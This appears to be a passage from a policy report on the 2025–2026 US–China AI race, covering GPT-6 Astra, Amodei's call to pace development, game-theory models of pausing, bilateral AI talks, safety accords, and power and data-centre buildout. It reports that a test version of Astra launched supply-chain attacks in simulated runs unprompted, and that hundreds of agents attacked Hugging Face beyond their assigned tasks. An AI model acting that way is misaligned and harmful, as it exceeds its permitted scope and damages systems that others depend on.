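Some people wouldn't call this intensification. If Moonshot did obtain banned chips, punishing it would be ordinary law enforcement, which a government might pursue even without a race. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* similarly recommends regulating "conduct, not code". Measures against distillation are also more defensive than offensive, since they protect a company's product from anyone who wants to copy it.

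Another objection is that a successful restriction could slow AI development overall, because a laboratory with fewer chips makes slower progress. It could also give the leader more room for precautions, as Aschenbrenner hoped. But O'Brien notes that American restrictions have already spurred China to develop its own technology, and Huawei showed a new AI computing system at the conference where Moonshot exhibited K3. Restrictions could slow Chinese laboratories for a few years while making the Chinese state invest more in chips than it otherwise would have.

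## GPT-6 Astra, the call to slow down and the US–China talks, 2026

Within about three weeks in September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the head of a rival laboratory called on the whole industry to slow down, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to regular talks on AI. This sequence is only limited evidence that a milestone can lead to talks rather than a faster race, because the two governments had already agreed on a dialogue in May, and neither has since offered to slow down.

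### Astra and the summer's incidents

OpenAI began giving selected organisations access to Astra on 3 September. The model scored 62.7 per cent on the standard version of the ARC Prize Foundation's test, which uses unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The best result in July was about 30 per cent.

Two days before the release, OpenAI had classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In the 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI made the public version refuse advanced hacking requests and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

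On 28 September AISI, the British testing institute, reported that an early version of Astra, tested with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, carried out supply-chain attacks in 29 per cent of simulated runs without being asked to. These attacks tamper with software that others rely on. OpenAI's previous model carried them out in 6 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

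Almost 700 of OpenAI's agents had already taken part in a real attack on Hugging Face in July, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, later told the UN Security Council that the company had slowed down before and would do so again. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that this undercuts the industry's usual argument that it is in a race it can't leave.

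Beijing showed little reaction to Astra itself. Ten days after the release, Chen Yixin, the security minister, warned about hacking, but the two American models he named were both older than Astra.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies must also slow the rate at which models become more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to help build its own successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what agents could do beyond their assigned task. He thought more capable agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

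The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
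3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with the rest of the world, including China.

Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, but he wasn't asking companies to stop training models. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

The essay also included conditions about China. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and he repeated his July requests on chips, chipmaking equipment and distillation. He also wanted action against chip smuggling and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Yet he accepted that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation.

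### How the offer looked from Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected the slowdown. He called the push for government action a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, and said "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

The Chinese government objected to different parts of the essay. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) also quotes a Global Times editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. The commerce ministry took the essay as further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony", although *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan,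 2026) notes that it was a company head's blog post, not White House policy.

The Global Times also interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The Global Times is a state newspaper, but a simple calculation supports Xiang's point.

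Suppose China is six months behind and both countries start to advance at half their previous speed. China now needs twelve months to reach the level the United States has today, so its delay has doubled. Chip controls would lengthen it further. If only the American laboratories slow to half speed, China catches up after twelve months. Amodei fears this second case, which is why he ties restraint to chip controls.

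Each side therefore has a reasonable objection to the other's preferred version. The 1946 American offer to put atomic energy under international control had a similar problem, because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told NPR that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to compute.

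Other countries share some of this suspicion. At the Security Council, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that safety measures must not become a way to deny technology to others. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

Amodei's first step, permanent evaluators, could still help Beijing by revealing a laboratory's progress sooner, provided that Beijing trusted the evaluators and learned what they found. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, seeing progress sooner makes restraint easier to sustain. But China still faced the chip controls Amodei wanted, and it was not getting the restraint he offered because Trump opposed slowing down.

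### When a pause is in each state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to show when the usual argument against a pause fails. That argument is that the state that stops first lets the other win, so both will keep racing even if both would prefer to stop. The paper appeared in May as a preprint, before peer review. Two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

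Two states each choose once whether to race or to pause. A state that builds superintelligence safely gets a payoff of 1. A state that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the winner takes everything when W is 1. If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −C, where C is the harm from that catastrophe. The winner loses control 15 per cent of the time if it raced and never if it paused.

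Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything, and the technology is fairly predictable. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5 if a safe win is worth 1. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 per cent, but a win now carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), where C is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win. This falls below 0.5 once C exceeds about 1.6, so neither state then gains by breaking a joint pause.

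The general rules are:

pause if the rival pauses: C ≥ (W ÷ r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1

pause even if the rival races: C ≥ ((1 − r)W ÷ r) × (e^(r/σ) − 1) × q − 1

Here r is the risk from racing (0.15), q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and σ measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The table applies these rules with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

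| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (level) | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: both race or both pause, depending on trust | C above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3: both race or both pause, depending on trust | C above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: the leader pauses and the follower races | C above 3.6 |

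Talks matter most where the outcome depends on trust, because each state would pause if it were sure the other would too. A credible promise can then end the race. Where C is low, the same promise doesn't help because each state would gain by breaking it. When one state has a large lead, the follower is the obstacle to a pause, since it has little chance of winning unless it races while the leader holds back.

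Less rivalry or more uncertainty makes a pause easier to sustain. For evenly matched states, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling σ has almost the same effect, because cutting corners then improves a state's odds less.

The result depends heavily on the model's definition of a pause. If both states pause, each keeps its original odds of winning, and one of them still gets superintelligence, but safely. The leader therefore gives up little by pausing. This makes the model a better fit for a slower, safer race like the one Amodei proposed than for a permanent ban, under which nobody would win.

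The result also depends on the assumption that pausing removes all the danger. If time alone didn't make the technology safe, the states would gain less by waiting. The 15 per cent is the paper's own estimate, based on surveys of AI researchers. At 5 per cent, the first threshold for level states rises from 1.6 to 2.9. The race is also assumed to end as soon as one state wins, so the loser can't go on to build a dangerous system of its own.

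Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications. Real governments can change course, choose something between racing and pausing, and disagree about the danger. Domestic politics can also lead them to act against their country's long-term interest.

The paper argues that governments have come to see the danger as more serious, which would make a pause more likely. But its evidence of state action comes mostly from 2023 and 2024, and includes an executive order by Joe Biden that Trump has since revoked. Trump has also said "Whoever wins AI wins", which implies a very large advantage for the winner, and in November he called the technology "almost completely good". In this model, a leader who believes both has little reason to pause, whatever his rival promises.

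### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A few days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments had agreed to a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). This was five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, two months before the attack on Hugging Face and well before Astra's release. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, which introduces a forum of specialists, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

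Shortly before Xi's return visit in September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue between the two countries.

On the morning of the summit, 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

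The White House announced the results the next night. The countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, open a channel for reporting incidents, and meet again by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, insisted that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

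Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that work on the dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported this as the launch, although according to the Chinese ministry the first session had taken place in September. Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

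Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

Nobody has published a text of this understanding, and VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. According to Rediff (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua said Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Xi had said something similar in September, and the foreign ministry's account didn't mention limits on military systems either, as the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) points out. Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, but the Chinese government hasn't publicly committed to it.

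The wording also leaves the governments to decide which operations count as major, and whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the reported understanding would extend that principle to more kinds of operation.

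Both armed forces have reasons to interpret it loosely. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before an enemy does. In September, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

### What neither side gave up

Neither government offered in these statements to train models more slowly, limit its compute or delay a release. Xi spoke about control over AI, not the speed of its development. Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead" and that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

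Trump's language softened a little. In September he had written "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. After Shenzhen he announced "joint guardrails" and said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", though not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value. At the same press conference he repeated that whoever wins, wins, according to Frudd (2026) in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*.

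Meanwhile the United States tried harder to slow China down. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Looser chip controls had been among Xi's main requests in September. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports a dispute over alleged Chinese spying connected with Nvidia, an allegation that China's foreign ministry called a smear. The dispute may have hardened the administration's position, so the restrictions were not necessarily a response to a Chinese model.

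Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Britain, which would take over the G20 presidency there, hoped to agree on an international AI safety pact by November 2027. According to a Politico report summarised by the Greek site Enikos, the plan would need American and Chinese approval, and the British government had not yet decided what the pact would contain.

### Why the talks happened

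Earlier diplomacy best explains why the dialogue exists, since the two governments agreed to it in May. They had already met in Geneva in 2024, and AI was part of a wider effort to improve relations that also covered tariffs and farm purchases. Mythos Preview may have made AI a more urgent subject before the May summit. Chinese officials were anxious about Mythos Preview by August, but nobody has shown that it led them to accept the talks.

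The summer's incidents better explain what the two sides decided to discuss. An agreement to report AI incidents makes more sense after hundreds of agents attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, and Bessent made his proposal two months later. The evidence is circumstantial, because the White House didn't name Hugging Face when it announced the channel. A warning system would also have been a natural first step without the attack, because it is cheap and doesn't require either side to limit its own AI.

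Astra is the weakest of the three explanations. It came almost four months after the agreement in principle, and neither Bessent nor the Chinese ministries gave it as a reason in their reported remarks. Its Critical rating could have strengthened the case within the American government for a channel, but no public evidence confirms this.

Competition over AI hasn't prevented the US and Chinese governments from discussing shared dangers, at least where doing so slows neither of them down, but the talks are not evidence that a capability milestone can make rivals more cooperative.

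### Voluntary controls and state laws

American AI policy also moved toward safety commitments, which a simple race model wouldn't predict. On 29 September, four days after the announcement on the dialogue, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

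At a meeting on 3 December, the White House and the companies set dates. By 31 December, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and should have announced a process for making sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Unexpected access of this kind is a fair description of what happened at Hugging Face. Minimum standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and a committee of each company's board should aim to review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

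Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice-president, JD Vance, praised it as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them. The companies may have hoped that a voluntary promise would make a law less likely. Even so, after accidents at American laboratories, the administration was asking for more precautions while saying it was in a race with China.

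Some states went further and passed laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, even though Trump had issued an order against state AI laws days earlier, citing the race with China.

Both laws came before Astra, so neither was a response to it. They are evidence against the broader claim that rivalry always brings deregulation, and they show that the outcome depends partly on who has the power to make the rules. The companies also disagree about state laws. Amodei proposed principles for federal legislation in a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but according to Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he opposes a broad override of state laws. OpenAI had asked the White House in 2025 for relief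 from those laws.

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). That is the day after the accord's first deadline. New York can fine companies that break the act.

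## Electricity and data centres in both countries

None of the milestones so far has clearly led to a new power plant or data centre. Governments and companies may not have responded by building, or they may have started projects that will take years to finish. Both countries are nonetheless building on a huge scale. China added 543 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity in 2025, about twice Germany's total, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. In the United States, four companies planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, mostly on chips and data centres.

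### How long a response takes to build

In the United States, getting electricity is often the slowest part of building a data centre. A manager at the turbine maker Mitsubishi Power said in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) that delivery times for gas turbines had reached five years. S&P Global also reports that Siemens Energy, a competitor, had no free slots until its 2028 financial year.

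A new power plant needs a grid connection too. The median time from application to operation is more than five years, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures cited by the law firm Foley & Lardner. That median covers only completed plants, and developers abandon most proposed plants. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that a transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight years, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*.

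| Project | Usual time | Finished, if begun just after Kimi K3 in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of a gas turbine | 5 years | Mid-2031 |
| American power plant, from application to operation | Over 5 years | After mid-2031 |
| Transmission line | 4 to 8 years | 2030 to 2034 |
| Data centre on federal land, under a 2025 deadline | Just under 3 years | Mid-2029 |

The developers of a typical US power plant that opened in 2026 had applied to connect it to the grid by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. We can therefore learn almost nothing about R1's effect by comparing how many megawatts opened before and after its release. A response should appear first in orders, permits and spending plans.

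Companies may build less than early signs such as grid connection requests suggest. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT had requests for 63 GW of new connections from large electricity users at the end of 2024 and 226 GW a year later. Data centres accounted for 77 per cent of the later figure, or about 174 GW. Developers want power for most of these by 2030. Foley & Lardner expects most to miss that date, based on how often proposed power plants fail to get connected, but data centres may do better.

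When suppliers have sold out, extra orders can also raise prices without adding much capacity. Utility Dive cites research showing that average gas-turbine prices rose from roughly $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months. That increase raises the cost of turbines for a 1 GW plant from about $2 billion to $3 billion. Data centres are only one cause of the higher prices, since factories, electrification and the retirement of old power plants also increase demand for turbines.

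The quickest way to get more power is to use plants that already exist. Trump is keeping coal-fired plants open, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *America has the chips. Here's what it's missing in race with China*. David Fishman, an energy consultant, told Fortune (2025) that China could turn to idle coal plants if AI demand outgrew its new renewable capacity.

### American orders on power and permits

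The US government made its first big move on AI infrastructure before R1. On 14 January 2025 President Biden signed *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), which required the defence and energy departments to look for at least three sites each on federal land. Companies would lease the sites and have frontier data centres running there by the end of 2027. Biden wrote that the country had to stay ahead of "competitors who, already, are racing to take the lead". DeepSeek had released V3 19 days earlier, and officials are unlikely to have written the 21-page order in that time.

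On 20 January, the day R1 came out, Trump signed *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (2025), which directed agencies to use emergency powers to speed up energy projects. He had promised the declaration during his campaign, according to E&E News' *Trump 'energy emergency' centers on tech boom, national defense*. In the order, he first complained about high energy prices. He also mentioned "hostile foreign actors" and the electricity needed for "the next generation of technology", but named neither China nor AI. He extended the emergency in January 2026 with *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy* (2026).

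Trump replaced Biden's order on 23 July 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). A data centre qualifies for help if, for example, it will draw more than 100 MW or its sponsor has committed at least $500 million. The order does three main things for such projects:

- It tells agencies to exempt more of them from detailed environmental review.
- It offers them federal land, including land on military bases.
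- It asks the Commerce Department to arrange loans, grants, tax incentives or agreements to buy their output, within existing budgets.

Biden and Trump both offered federal land for data centres, but they wanted different kinds of power. Biden required new clean electricity to match the data centres' demand, and he wanted companies to pay for the infrastructure without raising other customers' bills. Trump's order lists equipment for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants and leaves out wind and solar. That change reflects a dispute between the American parties and has little to do with rivalry with China.

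The July order doesn't mention China, but in the AI Action Plan, published the same day, the White House compared the two countries' grids and wrote that "America's path to AI dominance depends on changing this troubling trend." In a speech that day, Trump promised that the United States would build as much new generating capacity as China that year, according to E&E News' *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*.

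The United States built about a seventh as much new power capacity as China. VietTimes' *China's Energy Boom Aims to Close the AI Gap with the US*, which summarises a Nikkei Asia report, gives about 64 GW for the United States and an estimated 470 GW for China. The article's dates are unclear, but its estimate for China is lower than the official total for 2025, so it probably comes from shortly before the end of that year.

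American companies made the same comparison. Anthropic said China had added more than 400 GW of power capacity in a year, compared with "several dozen" in the United States, and blamed slow permits and grid connections. OpenAI warned of an "electron gap". Both companies would benefit from power that was cheaper and quicker to obtain, whatever China did. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told Congress in 2025 that America needed "energy in all forms" to win the AI race.

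Officials and companies cited China's power grid rather than a Chinese AI model. If Washington was reacting to China, it was reacting more to construction, as Richardson's equations assume, than to a capability milestone. But much of that construction has little to do with AI.

### What China's grid is for

*China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (pv magazine, 2026) and *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (Carbon Brief, 2026) report capacity figures from China's National Energy Administration. The figure for added thermal capacity is an estimate based on thermal capacity's growth rate.

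| Source | Added in 2025 | Total at the end of 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 GW | 1,200 GW | 35% |
| Wind | 119 GW | 640 GW | 23% |
| Thermal, mostly coal | Roughly 85 GW | Just over 1,500 GW | 6% |
| All sources | 543 GW | 3,890 GW | 16% |

China's boom in wind and solar power began before R1. The country added 22 per cent more wind and solar capacity in 2025 than the year before, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026), so it must have added about 356 GW in 2024. Renewable capacity overtook thermal capacity in 2023, according to REN21's *2026 China Case Study* (2026). Beijing wants the electricity for cars, factories and buildings, and wants to cut emissions and depend less on imported fuel. Fishman says that Chinese planners build ahead of demand, so they don't need a shock from abroad to start building.

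Anthropic expects that training a frontier model will require a 5 GW data centre in 2028. Ten data centres of that size, running day and night, would use about 4 per cent of the 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity that China generated in 2025.

The capacity figures also make the surplus look larger than it is. Wind and solar made up 47 per cent of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but supplied only 22 per cent of its electricity that year, because their output depends on weather and daylight. These plants produced about 16 per cent of their maximum output on average, so the 434 GW of wind and solar that China added in 2025 would supply an average of about 70 GW. That is still more than enough for the ten data centres, though the centres would need storage or other plants on calm nights.

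China's targets for 2026 to 2030 don't suggest a sudden acceleration either. The Straits Times reports a goal of 1,500 GW of new capacity, or 300 GW a year, well below the 2025 figure, though planners may have set a target they expect to beat. But the new energy plan, released in June, is the first national energy strategy to include AI's demand for electricity, according to DIGITIMES's *China makes AI power a national priority in new five-year energy plan* (2026).

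### China's data-centre plans

Since 2022, China's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" policy has moved data centres towards inland provinces with spare electricity. Huawei and Tencent have built AI infrastructure in one of them, Guizhou, according to Tom's Hardware's *China shifting massive AI data center complexes to rural provinces*.

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Chinese government was drafting a much larger programme, worth about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years. The Insider's *China to Spend $295 Billion on a Data-Centre Network to Push Out Nvidia* summarises the report. The state-owned telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres and link them into a single network by 2028. At least 80 per cent of the technology would come from Chinese suppliers, chiefly Huawei. The government would fund the programme mainly with long-term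 debt. Investment could reach 5 trillion yuan or more if the programme also covered the power grid. The plan was at an early stage, and Bloomberg's sources said the details could change.

Headlines about the programme emphasised rivalry. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes China as looking to outperform the United States. But The Insider lists health care, transport and city management as the programme's uses, which fit the practical approach that Di Dongsheng described. The rule on Chinese suppliers is easier to connect with the United States, because Beijing has learned from American export controls that depending on foreign chips is risky. The rule would make sense as a response to those controls even if no American laboratory had released a new model.

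The programme would cost about $59 billion a year, only 8 per cent of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026. The comparison understates China's effort, since building there is cheaper and the total excludes spending by private companies such as Tencent and Alibaba, which in February 2025 pledged 380 billion yuan over three years.

### American spending in 2025 and 2026

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft raised their combined capital spending from $410 billion in 2025 to a planned $725 billion in 2026, an increase of 77 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. The IEA likewise found that five large American technology companies spent over $400 billion in 2025 and expected the sum to grow by 75 per cent. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracked how the companies' forecasts for 2026 changed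 during the year:

| Company | Forecast in January | Change by July | Change from July to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | Up $20 billion | None |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | Up $20 billion | None |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | Low end up $15 billion, top up $10 billion | Low end up $5 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | Up by as much as $35 billion | Down $5 billion |
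| All four | Over $640 billion | Up to a range of $720–745 billion | Top of the range down $5 billion |

The companies had business reasons to spend more. Google's cloud revenue grew by 63 per cent in a year. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, grew by 40 per cent, and the company expected to remain short of capacity through 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Part of the increase in spending only covered higher prices. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned spending to more expensive components, and Meta also raised its forecast partly because memory chips cost more.

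By autumn, there were signs that investors might slow the spending. Finance.ua's *Tech Giants Lost $900 Billion in Market Value Because of AI*, which relays a Financial Times report, says that the four companies' shares fell after their third-quarter results. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45 billion more in the quarter than their businesses brought in, compared with a surplus of $36 billion a year earlier. SpaceX, which isn't one of the four, still planned to raise its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027.

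### Before and after R1, Mythos and K3

| Milestone | What changed afterwards | What was already under way |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | The four American companies spent $410 billion in 2025, up from about $250 billion in 2024; requests for large connections in Texas more than tripled | Stargate, higher spending plans, Biden's order on federal sites |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | In June, China released its energy plan and Bloomberg reported the data-centre programme | Five-year planning for 2026 to 2030; a wider infrastructure programme announced early in the year |
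| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Forecasts of American spending barely moved | The four companies' combined plans had reached $725 billion by the end of April |

Two growth rates are too few to show that R1 changed the trend in American spending, even though the R1 comparison looks the most dramatic. Spending grew by about 64 per cent in 2025 and was due to grow by 77 per cent in 2026. The 2024 total is also an estimate, based on Fitzgerald's remark that one quarter's spending in 2026 equalled 84 per cent of that year's total. He may count some costs differently from the Financial Times.

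China's June plans came two months after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, but their data-centre programme belongs to a package called "Six Networks", which the government had announced before then. China also draws up its energy plans on a five-year cycle. Mythos might have enlarged the programme or sped it up, but no public evidence shows that it did.

K3 provides the clearest test because the companies gave forecasts shortly before and after it. Their July forecasts came within weeks of K3, too soon for much new planning, so the October forecasts are more informative. By October, the top of the combined range had fallen by $5 billion. Microsoft had reduced its forecast because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

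Microsoft's reason shows that this test can miss a company's reaction to China. A company that can't get turbines or data-centre space can't spend more in the same year, however worried it is. Its reaction might appear only in orders for 2030, which companies seldom publish. The comparison also can't show what the companies would have spent if China had no AI industry. Domestic competition, customer demand and component prices were also changing, and any of them could have caused the increase without R1 or K3.

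### Who can slow American construction

In the United States, local opposition and grid backlogs can keep developers from building as fast as their money and equipment allow, so competition with China does not alone set the pace. Communities resist data centres and power lines, and opponents can fight a new plant in court and before local zoning boards. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, fell so far behind that it stopped accepting applications for new connections for several years. When it reopened in 2026, more than 300 GW of requests were waiting.

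The November 2026 elections added to the uncertainty. Democrats won control of Congress, starting in January, and are preparing tougher rules for AI and data centres, partly to protect households from rising electricity prices. Trump used the rivalry with China to argue for faster construction, but many voters were more concerned about their bills.

The United States doesn't make enough transformers and buys some of them from China. Di argues that if the United States turns to renewable energy, China's hold on the supply chain for that technology could limit American computing power. China may therefore be able to withhold some of the equipment American data centres need to run their chips, much as the United States can withhold chips from China.

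### Whether cheap power can make up for weaker chips

Several people think China's electricity can make up for American export controls. China's own chips do less computation per unit of electricity than Nvidia's best. Huawei compensates by linking hundreds of its Ascend chips into one system, which uses considerably more power. Elon Musk has predicted that China will eventually "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because it is adding electricity so quickly.

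The amount of computing a country gets depends on whichever runs out first, chips or power:

usable compute = work per chip × the smaller of (chips available) and (power for servers ÷ power per chip)

Suppose an efficient chip draws 1.6 kilowatts, including its share of the server, and does one unit of work. A weaker chip draws 0.8 kilowatts and does a fifth as much work. Cooling and other overheads take a fifth of each data centre's electricity. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements of Nvidia's or Huawei's products.

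| Situation | Chips available | Power supply | Chips that can run | Usable compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient chips, enough power | 50,000 | 100 MW | 50,000 | 50,000 units |
| Efficient chips, too little power | 50,000 | 60 MW | 30,000 | 30,000 units |
| Weaker chips, same power | 250,000 | 100 MW | 100,000 | 20,000 units |
| Weaker chips, more power | 250,000 | 250 MW | 250,000 | 50,000 units |
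| Weaker chips in short supply | 150,000 | 250 MW | 150,000 | 30,000 units |

The weaker chips match the efficient ones when they use two and a half times as much electricity, but that electricity needn't cost more. VietTimes gives a price of about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for Chinese data centres, a third of the American price. At those prices, electricity would cost about $66 million a year for a 250 MW data centre in China and about $79 million for a 100 MW one in the United States.

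But matching the efficient chips also takes five times as many weaker ones. A data centre with only 150,000 weaker chips does 40 per cent less work than its rival, and extra power stations can't make up the difference. Even 250,000 weaker chips may fall short in practice, because large groups of chips lose time exchanging data. If that reduced their output by a fifth, matching the rival would take 312,500 chips and about 313 MW, and the Chinese electricity bill would rise to $82 million.

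The example also shows why American companies complain about power. VietTimes reports a possible shortfall of 44 GW for American data centres by 2028. If companies have chips they can't plug in, extra electricity immediately gives them more compute. Abundant power removes one obstacle for China, but its value depends on how many chips the country can make or obtain from abroad.

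## How far China trails, and what chip controls have done

Most estimates published in 2026 put Chinese models three to ten months behind American ones, and one analyst put the gap at only 3 per cent. If chips limit China more than electricity does, American chip controls ought to have left Chinese models much further behind.

### Counting the months

To measure a capability gap in time, analysts choose a test, note the follower's score, find out when the leader first did as well, and count the months in between. A GitHub user, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives this as a formula:

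gap = follower's release date − date when a leading model first scored at least as high

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released in June 2026, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. The best American model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

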